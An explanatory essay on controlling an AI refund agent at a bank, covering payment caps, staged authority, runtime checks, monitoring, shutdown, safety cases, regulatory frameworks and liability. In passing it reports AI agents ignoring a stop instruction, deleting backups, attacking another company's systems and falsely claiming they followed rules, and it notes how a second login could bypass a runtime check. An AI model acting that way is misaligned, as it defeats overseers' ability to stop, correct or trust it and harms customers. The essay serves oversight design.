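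Setting the cap also takes judgement. Suppose the agent normally pays about 1,000 refunds a day averaging £35, or £35,000 in total. A fault that adds £10,000 a day would stay under the cap and cost £3.65 million in a year, so the bank might want a monthly cap as well. But if the bank wrongly charges 5,000 customers a £35 fee, the cap will stop the agent after about 1,430 legitimate refunds, and the remaining customers will have to wait until someone raises it.

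Raising a limit creates its own risk. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US broker supervisor FINRA, lists common failings. Some firms set limits too high for their business. Others raise a limit for the day without approval or forget to lower it afterwards. The bank could require a second person to approve any increase and have the software restore the old limit at midnight.

Like any payment limit, the £50,000 cap doesn't prevent wrongful refusals or stop the agent from sending one customer's records to another. The bank could limit how many records the agent opens in an hour, which would prevent a mass leak, but disclosing even one abuse victim's new address could be disastrous.

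Hard limits work best when harm builds up gradually and software can measure it. Software can't count wrongful refusals without knowing which ones are wrong. The bank could instead forbid the agent to refuse anyone and have it send every case it doesn't pay to a clerk. On the figures above, clerks would receive 9,000 cases a day. At three minutes a case, that would take about 64 clerks working seven hours each. A narrower rule, such as sending clerks only the refusals on accounts marked as bereaved or vulnerable, would be much cheaper but would miss customers whose accounts have no marker.

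### Actions the bank can take back

The bank could hold each refund for 24 hours. If the agent starts overpaying at noon and someone notices by evening, the bank can cancel the payments before any money leaves. Reid and colleagues recommend cancellation windows like this, and checkpoints that let a firm return a long-running task to an earlier state. They also suggest that automated rules could handle low-risk, reversible actions, which would leave people more time for irreversible ones.

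The evidence comes mostly from individual incidents. A rollback restored the database at Replit, but the agent at PocketOS deleted the backups along with the live data. A bank should therefore keep its means of recovery out of the agent's reach. It should also test the recovery process beforehand, because Knight's attempt to undo its software change spread the fault to seven more servers.

A 24-hour hold helps only with problems that the bank finds within 24 hours. The bank would probably notice a sudden surge in refunds in time, but not the once-a-day fault that takes a clerk 125 days to find by sampling. The hold also makes every customer wait, including someone who needs the £105 for food. The bank could make fewer customers wait by holding only larger refunds.

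Refusals can be hard to reverse because, although the bank can always pay later, a customer who has given up won't ask. If the bank records which version of the agent made each refusal, it can reopen every affected case when it finds a fault, without waiting for appeals. Once a record is disclosed, the bank can't take it back. A short delay before letters go out is useful mainly because it gives another check time to run.

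### Extending authority in stages

The bank doesn't have to give the agent its full authority on the first day. It could start with a small set of cases and a low cap, then raise both as evidence accumulates:

| Stage | What the agent may pay alone | Daily cap | Correct refund decisions needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, because clerks approve every refund | £0 | 300 in a row |
| 2 | Duplicate fees up to £50 | £5,000 | 3,000 in a row |
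| 3 | Any fee up to £100 | £20,000 | 3,000 in a row, including the new types |
| 4 | Any refund up to £200 | £50,000 | |

By the rule of three, 300 correct decisions rule out failure rates above about 1%, and 3,000 rule out rates above about 0.1%. At £35 a refund, the second stage would allow about 140 refunds a day and last three weeks. The bank could lose at most £105,000 in that time. This limits its losses while it still knows little about the agent, but it causes delay and requires about 150 hours of grading for each set of 3,000 decisions.

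Reid and colleagues similarly recommend that firms start testing with a few agents and a limited range of actions in a sealed environment, then add complexity as they gain trust in their controls.

A stage can reveal only the faults that its cases trigger. Knight also introduced its code gradually, but the orders that set off Power Peg didn't arrive until the exchange's programme began on 1 August, so the days beforehand didn't expose the problem with the eighth server. Similarly, if the AI handled only complaints about duplicate fees for three weeks, the bank would learn almost nothing about how it would handle complaints from bereaved families.

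The bank also needs a way to withdraw authority. Kaul and colleagues propose a "standing delegation", a long-term permission that cannot authorise any action directly. Before each round of work, software uses it to issue a short-lived permission under the latest rules. If the refund agent's permissions lasted an hour and the bank cut its limit at noon, the old limit would expire by one o'clock. The bank could also return the agent to an earlier stage whenever the supplier changes the model.

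### Checking each action before it happens

A runtime check examines each proposed action just before it takes effect, so it can stop a refund that breaks a rule. A daily cap would let that refund through if it fell within the limit.

Kaul and colleagues' AgentBound framework combines three judgements about each action. One comes from the agent's permissions and another from the owner's written rules. The third comes from the system that would carry out the action, which declares facts such as the action's risk and whether it can be reversed. Each judgement can permit the action, require a review or deny it, and the strictest one prevails. A manager's approval can satisfy a review, but it can't extend the agent's permissions, so it couldn't allow a £300 refund when the limit is £200.

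Suppose the agent proposes to pay £150 to the customer whose account has an investigator's hold until Friday. Her refund is within the agent's permissions, and the payment system might require a review because payments are hard to recover. The bank's own rule forbids any payment during a hold, so AgentBound would block it. This is easy to enforce if the hold is recorded as a marker with an end date. If it is a sentence in the account notes, the check has to interpret it and may make the same mistake as the agent.

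Strictness also matters when a check combines several kinds of risk into one score. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) uses a language model to score an action on several types of risk and takes a weighted average out of 100. Under its sample thresholds, an action that scores below 30 goes ahead automatically and one that scores above 60 goes to a person. Suppose a letter scores 10 on nine types of risk and 100 on privacy. With equal weights, its average is 19, so it would be sent automatically. *AURA* also measures how unevenly the risk is spread and recommends reviewing outliers, which should catch the letter. Blocking any action with even one extreme score would be simpler and safer.

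Kaul and colleagues designed a benchmark for AgentBound that would measure, among other things, how many violations get past it, but they had no results when they published in June 2026. The evidence is better for Anthropic's AI reviewer for Claude Code, which caught most overreaching actions and rarely blocked ordinary ones, though Anthropic tested it only on its own staff's use of Claude Code.

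A runtime check also controls only the actions that pass through it. If the refund agent has a second login that reaches the payment system directly, AgentBound can't block what the agent does there. The bank has to close such routes, keep the rules up to date and decide what happens when the checking service fails. Stopping all refunds during an outage would be safest for the bank's money but hard on customers.

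### Watching for patterns

Some harm is visible only across many actions. Marín and Chaudhary propose RiskGate, which monitors an agent continuously and tightens its limits as risk grows. It allows an action only if the agent's estimated ability to act correctly exceeds the estimated hidden risk by a safety margin. The hidden risk has three parts: changes in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups, and sequences of actions that are more dangerous than each action alone.

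One of their examples is a fraud made up of five $4,800 transfers, each below the $5,000 level that requires a second approval. RiskGate looks for three or more such transfers to the same destination that total more than $5,000. In the example it blocks the fifth transfer, after $19,200 has gone, although the rule as written should have applied to the third. A bank could use a similar rule to catch a refund agent that splits a £300 refund into two payments, but it would have to lower the minimum from three payments to two.

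Another of their examples is closer to the problem of wrongful refusals. An agent screens 500 loan applications, and its rejection rate for a minority group would climb from 12% to 38% while everyone else's stayed at 12%. An ordinary statistical test would detect the gap after about 408 applications. RiskGate responds after 300 because it also checks whether the gap has passed a set target. But its overall health score gives much less warning because the other measures look healthy. After 300 applications, the score is still on course to reach zero only after about 1,519. A bank should therefore monitor each measure separately.

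These examples are calculations from assumed numbers. Marín and Chaudhary state that they have not measured detection rates, false alarms or delays, or compared RiskGate with other systems on real or simulated records. Like AgentBound, RiskGate had no test results when they published it in April 2026.

The case for continuous monitoring is stronger than the case for using RiskGate to do it. Marín and Chaudhary cite simulations by Rath in which drift typically began after 73 interactions and cut agents' task success by 42%. A copy of the refund agent that handles ten cases a day would reach 73 interactions in just over a week, long before a yearly risk assessment.

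False alarms are one drawback. If the bank compares five groups of customers every day, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get at least one false alarm on about 23% of days (1 − 0.95⁵), assuming the comparisons are independent. Marín and Chaudhary's correction lowers the chance to 1% per comparison. The bank would then get a false alarm on about 5% of days, but would take longer to notice a real difference.

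RiskGate can tighten its own limits, but mostly only people can loosen them. This stops an attacker from gradually getting the system to relax them. Marín and Chaudhary defend this asymmetry by arguing that someone can review and reverse a wrongly blocked action, but nobody can undo a fraud once the money has gone. Their argument is convincing for transfers to strangers but less so for refunds, where a customer may never challenge a wrongful refusal. When monitoring finds a problem, the bank should therefore send more cases to clerks rather than tell the agent to refuse more often.

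Monitoring also has to lead to action. Knight's staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened, but the screen they were watching could not block an order. On the refunds desk, the system could automatically pause payments when the total is unusual, while a clerk investigates.

### Stopping the agent

OpenClaw didn't stop when Summer Yue told it to, which shows why a stop control shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. The bank can cancel an agent's login at the payment system, so that its requests fail even if it keeps making them.

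Shutdown is more complicated when agents can start other agents. Reid and colleagues warn that stopping a supervising agent may leave its helpers running unseen. They recommend that a shutdown spread to every helper, that each helper expire after a set time, and that the platform cap the number of helpers and the resources they can use. The time limit stops a helper even if the shutdown signal never reaches it.

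People also need to know when to use the control. Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. The SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The bank could decide in advance that any clerk may stop the agent without a manager's consent, and that payments stop automatically if refunds in an hour reach three times the usual amount.

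A drill would show whether this works. The bank could give the agent test complaints designed to trigger overpayments, connect it to a payment system that moves no real money, and measure the time until the last payment. If stopping takes ten minutes, about 70 more cases go through, which could cost up to £14,000. FINRA similarly recommends testing whether brokers' automatic blocks trigger. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known faults among the cases people review, to see whether the reviewers notice them.

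Stopping the agent unnecessarily also disrupts service, because about 420 customers an hour would have to wait or go to clerks. If staff expect criticism for a false alarm, they may hesitate to stop the agent when the alarm is real. The bank should therefore expect some unnecessary stops and have enough clerks available to handle urgent cases.

### Looking for unsafe actions

A bank still has to decide where to put these controls. A conventional risk assessment often starts with parts that might break, but the refund agent can cause harm even when every part works. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts instead with the harm the bank wants to avoid.

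Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system, and what commands each controller can give and what information it receives. For each command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe. Finally, they look for what could lead to each unsafe command and turn their findings into requirements.

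Applied to the refund agent's command to pay, the four ways look like this:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it when it should | A bereaved daughter doesn't get her £105 |
| The agent gives it when it shouldn't | A customer receives £150 while her account is on hold |
| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays before it has checked for an earlier refund |
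| The agent stops it too soon or continues it too long | A monthly refund continues after the bank has corrected the fee |

The analysis includes the daughter's refusal even though nothing broke. In the case of the payment made during a hold, the analysts might find that an investigator can place the hold after the agent has read the account but before the money leaves. The payment system would then need to check for a hold at the moment of payment, which would protect the customer regardless of what the agent had read.

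The same method fits Knight's failure well. Sending an order was unsafe once the customer's order was complete. One part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but the router never received that information. An analyst tracing what information the router needed could have found the missing connection without predicting that a technician would skip a server.

STPA takes time, and its results depend on how complete the diagram is. If the analysts leave out a shared file through which agents influence each other, the four prompts won't reveal it. The method also doesn't estimate how often an unsafe action will occur, so the bank still needs tests and monitoring. But it is a more systematic way to find risks than asking managers which failures seem likely.

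### Making the case for safety

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. It breaks that claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Industries such as nuclear power and railways have long used safety cases.

For the refund agent, one claim might be that wrongful refunds can't cost the bank more than £50,000 in a day. The bank could support it like this:

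| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every refund passes through the capped payment system | The agent's login fails on every other payment route |
| The system counts each refund before releasing it | The total stays below £50,000 when 1,000 copies ask to pay at once |
| Nobody can raise the cap alone | The software rejects an increase with only one approval |

None of this evidence requires the bank to predict what the agent will do. A claim that the agent treats bereaved customers fairly would be much harder to support. The bank would need graded decisions on enough bereavement cases, and its experts might disagree about the grades. If it can't support that claim, it can narrow the agent's stated use to exclude those complaints and send them to clerks.

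People can also end up using a safety case to defend a decision that managers have already made. Before the market access rule took effect, Knight's staff assessed the firm's compliance mainly by listing the existing controls and confirming that each one worked, then concluded that the firm met the rule. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. The firm fixed that problem but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

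An official at the SEC said afterwards that brokers should consider how each component might malfunction and what would limit the harm. The bank could ask its internal auditors, or someone else with no stake in the launch, to look for ways the £50,000 claim could be false. They would need to repeat this after any relevant change. If the bank later lets the agent issue refunds as gift vouchers through another supplier, the first smaller claim no longer holds, and the agent could cost the bank more than £50,000 in a day.

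## Should existing frameworks be extended or replaced?

A bank could adopt most of the controls described so far by itself, under existing rules. Regulators and researchers disagree about whether those rules are enough. Some would apply them to agents with adjustments, and some would rebuild the parts that don't work for agents. Others want legal duties on the companies that make and adapt the models, or would not let agents act entirely alone.

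### Applying the rules that exist

US bank regulators have chosen to work within existing rules, but their April 2026 guidance on model risk management left agents out. The OCC explained that agents and generative AI (models that produce content such as text or images) were too new and fast-changing to include. The regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including agents. The guidance isn't binding, and the regulators promised not to criticise banks for departing from it. They expected it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece in American Banker, objected that excluding agents left bankers to work out how to handle them themselves.

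On 4 November, the OCC filled some of the gap with a framework for its bank examiners, announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). Following an executive order published in October, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for whatever US law previously called artificial intelligence, so the bulletin concerns everyday banking systems, not machines cleverer than people.

The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If the refund agent pays the wrong person, the bank has an operational risk. If the agent misstates a fee, the bank has a compliance risk. The bank doesn't have to set a separate limit on how much AI risk it will accept. The framework's sixteen components, such as privacy, testing and cybersecurity, fall under six pillars:

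| Pillar | What it covers | On the refunds desk |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | Refunds of up to £200 and letters to customers |
| Risk | What follows if its output or action is unsuitable | A customer wrongly loses £60 |
| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Payment limits, privacy rules and clerks' approval |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | The head of refunds |
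| Resilience | Containing and recovering from failures while critical work continues | A way to stop payments, and clerks who can take over |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Tests, records, supplier checks and audit |

Examiners can also place each use of AI in one of four illustrative tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for doing so: a decision's consequences, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well the bank can explain the output, and where the system came from. Tier 4, the lowest, covers human-controlled uses that expose no customer or financial data, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Tier 1 covers uses with significant autonomy and a possible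 effect on customers or finances.

The OCC puts real-time credit decisions in Tier 1 and agent-initiated messages to customers in Tier 2, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The refund agent messages customers and also pays them without approval, so it would probably be in Tier 1.

Technical sophistication doesn't determine an agent's tier. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Ranking agents this way is sensible because a bank can usually work out what a wrong payment would cost, even when it can't estimate how likely one is.

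The best argument for using existing categories is that a customer refused a £60 refund is equally badly off whether a clerk, a script or an agent refused it, and her legal rights shouldn't depend on which it was. A separate AI rulebook would also lead to disputes over whether a refund script with one language-model step counts as AI. The existing categories already have staff, budgets and reporting lines.

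The National Law Review reports that the OCC recognises two particular problems with existing methods. Conventional validation may not suit systems whose output varies and whose suppliers often change them, and an agent may do harm while still running normally in the technical sense.

The OCC's framework deals less well with failures that affect several AI systems at once. Examiners assign a risk tier to each use of AI separately, and the OCC avoids implying that banks must add up their AI risk across uses. A bank's refund, fraud and complaints agents could each have suitable controls and still fail at the same time because they run on the same model. The OCC partly addresses this by asking examiners to consider how much a bank depends on a few suppliers (Greenberg Traurig, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems*, 2026).

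The UK also relies mainly on general rules. Reed and colleagues explain that the FCA sets outcomes that firms must achieve and holds certain senior staff personally responsible for them. The FCA has suggested it is unlikely to accept an AI system's autonomy as a defence, but the Mills Review left the question to future reform of liability rules.

### Rebuilding the parts that break

Reid and colleagues would extend many familiar practices to agents, including background checks on suppliers. But they think some problems need new science and new shared infrastructure, especially when agents from different organisations meet. They therefore ask, as part of their framework, how far one organisation's authority reaches.

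In the simplest setting, the bank runs every agent involved. If its intake agent keeps confusing its refund agent, the bank can rewrite either one. In a second setting, several organisations share a set of rules. For example, the bank's agent might settle disputed card payments with other banks' agents under terms that a card network enforces. The bank can control its own agent but depends on the network to discipline the others.

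The hardest setting is an open one, where nobody is in charge. A customer's personal agent might write to the refund agent, argue with it and try again 40 times in slightly different wording. The bank can't inspect that agent or change its instructions. Reid and colleagues recommend that the bank start from distrust, containing and verifying every interaction. They also want public standards and infrastructure, such as reliable ways to identify agents, which no single bank could build.

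This is a useful correction to the OCC's approach, because even a thorough examination of one bank gives no control over agents that belong to other people. It is unclear how urgent the problem is. When Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting agents to each other, and those that did usually passed along the full original request. But customers were starting to use their own agents, which they can do without a risk department's permission.

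Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations and let each firm choose its own controls. They are therefore clearer about the limits of what a bank can do than about who should be required to act beyond those limits.

### Duties for developers and suppliers

Reed and colleagues go further and doubt that a firm using agents can still foresee and control the risks it is accountable for. They cite Fraser and Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only when the same party has both knowledge and control. A bank that uses an agent may have too little of both to meet that condition.

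This is partly because several companies contribute to the finished agent. One company develops the model, and another may adapt it for customer service before the bank deploys it. The developer knows the model's general limits but not how the bank will use it. The company that adapts the model makes the changes that matter most for refunds, though it is often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The bank knows its customers and its handbook, but may never hear about a weakness the developer found in testing.

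Reed and colleagues would keep the bank mainly responsible and give the other companies legal duties that match what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft helped fund the research, but the proposal would add to the duties of companies like Microsoft, so the funding is not an obvious reason to doubt it.

The EU's AI Act already does some of this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to document their training and testing and to pass information to companies that adapt the models. But the information is generic. A developer can disclose known biases in its training data, but probably can't predict how the risks would differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

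Financial regulators can also oversee some suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act covers important technology suppliers to financial firms, and the UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". Reed and colleagues expect major AI providers to come under the UK regime by the end of 2026. They would then have governance duties similar to those of the firms they supply.

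The OCC, by contrast, generally holds a bank accountable for an AI system that it outsources. According to Greenberg Traurig, this applies even to a "fourth party", such as an AI company whose model is built into a product that the bank buys from someone else. The bank may have no contract with that company and may not know that it is involved. Being accountable gives the bank a strong reason to find out, but it also creates the mismatch between responsibility and control that Reed and colleagues object to.

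### Withholding full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) took a stricter position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, arguing that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. Their scale begins with a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next. Further up, the model chooses between branches, selects tools, and decides whether to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code without limits that people set beforehand.

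The refund agent is one level below full autonomy on the scale, because it chooses its own steps but uses only tools that the bank provides. A ban on full autonomy, read literally, would allow it. But the reasoning behind the ban applies at every level, and would support having clerks approve any decision that could seriously hurt a customer.

This position is attractive because it requires little foresight. A bank that can't show how its agent will treat bereaved customers doesn't let the agent decide their cases. Waiting also keeps the choice open, since a bank can give an agent more authority next year but can't easily rehire the experienced clerks it has let go.

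For now, the benefits banks would give up may also be modest. Reid and colleagues found no clear use yet for flexible, highly autonomous agents that deal with customers.

The main objection is that human approval is expensive and often poor. The refund agent would need about 71 reviewers, and Mitchell and Ghosh themselves later warned, with Passi, that such reviewers lose their skills. A bank that keeps a person nominally in charge could therefore bear most of the cost and still face much of the original risk. The position is more convincing where a bank removes a type of decision from the agent entirely than where a clerk approves the agent's proposals all day.

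Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority offered a compromise in 2026 when it published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Reid and colleagues recommend as a guide to managing single agents. The framework advises firms to start by choosing suitable uses for an agent and limiting its tools and autonomy. It also advises them to make people meaningfully accountable, require human approval at important points, test and monitor the agent throughout its life, and inform and train its users.

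A bank that followed Singapore's guidance would end up with many of the controls in the OCC's framework. The main difference is that the OCC starts with the risks a bank already manages and asks what AI adds to them, while Singapore starts with the agent and asks what it should be able to do. Singapore's approach seems better suited to a bank that is still designing its agent, because removing a tool is much easier before anyone depends on it.

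Another compromise would be to license agents, as the UK plans to do with self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for certifying vehicles and their operators, including what Reed and colleagues describe as effectively a driving test. But they point out that such schemes are specific to one activity. The model behind the refund agent, by contrast, could also be drafting contracts for another customer.

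### Is an agent like an employee?

Much of this disagreement depends on how closely an agent resembles an employee. Firms already take responsibility for staff whose behaviour they can't fully predict. If agents are similar enough, extending the existing rules should work reasonably well.

The best-known rogue trading cases support that view. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, lost £827 million. He hid his losses because he ran both the trading and the office that settled the trades. Internal auditors had recommended separating the two jobs in 1994. Barings needed ordinary segregation of duties, which doesn't depend on predicting what a trader will do and would limit an AI agent in much the same way.

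Leeson's case also suggests that deterrence matters less than it first appears. The threat of dismissal didn't stop him, and probably gave him a reason to hide his losses. An agent has no job to protect, although some agents still falsely report that they have followed the rules. Deterrence probably matters more for ordinary staff. A clerk who is unsure about a payment checks it partly because she could be embarrassed or punished if it were wrong. When an agent does her work, the bank has to replace that caution with checks in software.

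Speed is a more serious difference. A clerk who handles 140 complaints a day and misreads a rule that affects 1% of them would get about seven wrong in a five-day week. The refund agent, with the same misreading, would get 700 wrong in seven days. A manager who reviews the desk every Friday would catch both errors at the same time, but the agent's would have affected 100 times as many customers.

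Agents are easier to manage than people in some respects because a bank can copy them. It can correct the instructions for 1,000 copies of an agent in an afternoon, whereas some clerks will miss a memo about the change and others will forget it. It can also run the same complaint through an agent 50 times, whereas a clerk would remember the first attempt. But a bad correction spreads just as quickly as a good one.

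Reid and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that the resulting shared failures have no equivalent among independently minded employees, because a bad incentive can affect thousands of people at once. At Wells Fargo, an American bank, staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised, and by 2016 the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over such practices. But most of the bank's staff didn't take part, and some reported what was happening. A thousand copies of one agent would be much less likely to include one that objected.

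Employees are also easier to question. A clerk may lie about her reasons, but a manager can interview her, ask her colleagues and compare the answers. An agent's written reasons may have little to do with what produced its decision. Reed and colleagues add that agents imitate causal reasoning and may mistake correlation for causation. For example, an agent might detect that customers who mentioned a solicitor usually received refunds. Those customers may have mentioned one because their claims were strong, but the agent could start paying anyone who uses the word.

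An agent from an outside supplier may also be more willing to take risks than the bank is, and Reed and colleagues warn that this is hard to detect or correct. The bank can check a new clerk's references and watch how she handles doubtful cases, and she already has some idea of what a bank is like. The comparison with clerks is therefore a good reason to hold the bank responsible for its agents, but not to supervise them in the same way.

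### Can a bank know enough?

The OCC and Reed et al. agree that the bank should remain responsible, but they differ more over whether the bank can learn what it needs to know by asking its suppliers.

A contract can help with this. According to the National Law Review, the OCC encourages a bank to consider whether its suppliers must warn it before changing a model, whether it can see what their agents are doing, and whether it may test, restrict or stop using the system. A large bank can probably negotiate such terms. A small bank that rents the same model as thousands of other customers may have to accept the standard contract, which is a good reason to write some of these duties into law.

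Contracts and laws can't make a supplier disclose a problem it doesn't know about. OpenAI didn't realise at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, although it had built the model and was running the tests. Moving duties up the supply chain would therefore help most when a developer knows about a problem and doesn't disclose it, and much less when the problem appears only after the bank combines the model with its own handbook, tools and customers.

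How much the bank needs to know also depends on the harm. The bank can cap daily refunds without understanding the model, but to prevent unfair refusals it has to find out which customers the agent treats badly and why. The OCC's approach is therefore fairly convincing for financial losses that software can count. Reed and colleagues are more persuasive about discrimination and misjudged complaints, where the bank needs information that perhaps only its suppliers have.

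### Does voluntary guidance change what banks do?

The OCC's November framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the framework's language is largely permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. A bank could cite that wording to justify ignoring the framework.

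Banks have reason to pay attention to the framework because examiners can use it to decide what to ask, and a bank that has no good answer may be in trouble under older rules that are binding. Quartz (2026) reported in June, before the framework existed, that US examiners were already asking about AI in routine examinations, particularly whether AI tools were using information they weren't authorised to use. State bank supervisors gave their own examiners a framework in September, according to Steptoe.

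Within four weeks of the OCC's announcement, the law firms Steptoe, Greenberg Traurig, Jones Day and Mayer Brown had all published notes about it. Greenberg Traurig suggests that banks keep an inventory of their AI uses, write down testable limits for each agent, and plan for an agent that works incorrectly as well as one that stops working. Such notes are a plausible way for voluntary guidance to spread, although law firms benefit when clients worry about regulation.

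Guidance can also affect penalties. Reed and colleagues explain that UK regulators often state or imply that a firm which followed their guidance will only have to put a failure right for the future. That rewards firms for following guidance they could legally ignore. It also weakens rules that look absolute, because a firm required to achieve an outcome may in practice only have to show that it took proper care.

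All this is evidence that banks notice guidance, but it doesn't show that guidance makes their agents safer. Nobody appears to have compared banks' losses or customers' complaints before and after such guidance, and the November framework is too recent for that kind of study.

Binding rules don't guarantee better results either. Knight Capital was legally required to have limits that would have stopped its faulty orders, but it didn't have them. Reed and colleagues also criticise the AI Act for specifying processes in so much detail that compliance tends to become a box-ticking exercise. However, binding rules let a regulator act before a loss and penalise firms that ignore them. That advantage seems worth having for simple measures, such as a software limit on total payments. The case is less clear for fairness to bereaved customers, where a regulator would struggle to write a rule precise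 enough to enforce.

### Who should pay for a loss nobody could foresee?

Who pays is becoming a more pressing question. American Banker cites a report by MIT and the insurance broker Gallagher Re that found US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because few companies used generative AI in 2021 and there were probably few lawsuits that year.

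Suppose a supplier updates its model without telling the bank, and the new version misreads some dates. The refund agent wrongly refuses £60 refunds to 2,000 customers, a total of £120,000, before anyone notices. The bank had tested the previous version properly, and the supplier had no reason to expect the fault.

If liability depends only on whether the bank took reasonable care, the bank might owe nothing and the customers would bear the loss. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for human agents and machines usually depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions the responsible party took. They also cite the legal scholar Selbst, who argues that many AI errors are not foreseeable unless people can understand how the system works. An unpredictable agent could then cost a bank less than a predictable one, because the bank would have to compensate fewer of the people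 the agent harmed.

Other legal rules avoid that result. Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation that chooses to use an AI system is responsible for what the system does with personal data. Regulators in France, the UK, Italy and Greece took this view of Clearview AI, whose software collected more than three billion images of faces from the internet, and held the company, not the algorithm, responsible for the collection. Similarly, under the UN's model law on automated contracts, the organisation using the system is bound by the deals the system makes, unless the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was doing something unintended.

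Under that approach, the bank in the refunds example would repay all 2,000 customers. This seems fair even though the bank did nothing careless, because it chose to use the agent and saves money by using it, while the customers had no say and could not have protected themselves. The bank also holds the account records, so it can find everyone affected. The OCC's framework suggests that banks do this after an AI error and have someone independent verify that every customer received what they were owed.

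Repaying customers doesn't settle whether the bank should bear the whole £120,000. Under the principle Reed and colleagues propose, the supplier would probably pay a share, because it made the change and could have given notice. The bank might pay the rest, because it had no check that would have detected a sudden rise in refusals. A contract could produce the same division, but only if the bank had managed to negotiate it.

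Fines would do little to prevent faults that neither company could have found, but a fine for having no way to notice 2,000 wrongful refusals would at least encourage banks to monitor for them.

Very large losses are harder to share out, and insurers are already wary of them. If the same update affected 500 banks equally, the refunds would total £60 million, and a small supplier might go bankrupt before it had paid much of its share. If it did, each bank would have to cover most of its own £120,000. A bank could easily afford that, but the sum would be much larger for a fault that ran for a year or affected mortgages. A bank that knows it will have to repay customers whatever the cause has good reason to limit the agent's authority so that it can afford the losses if something goes wrong.
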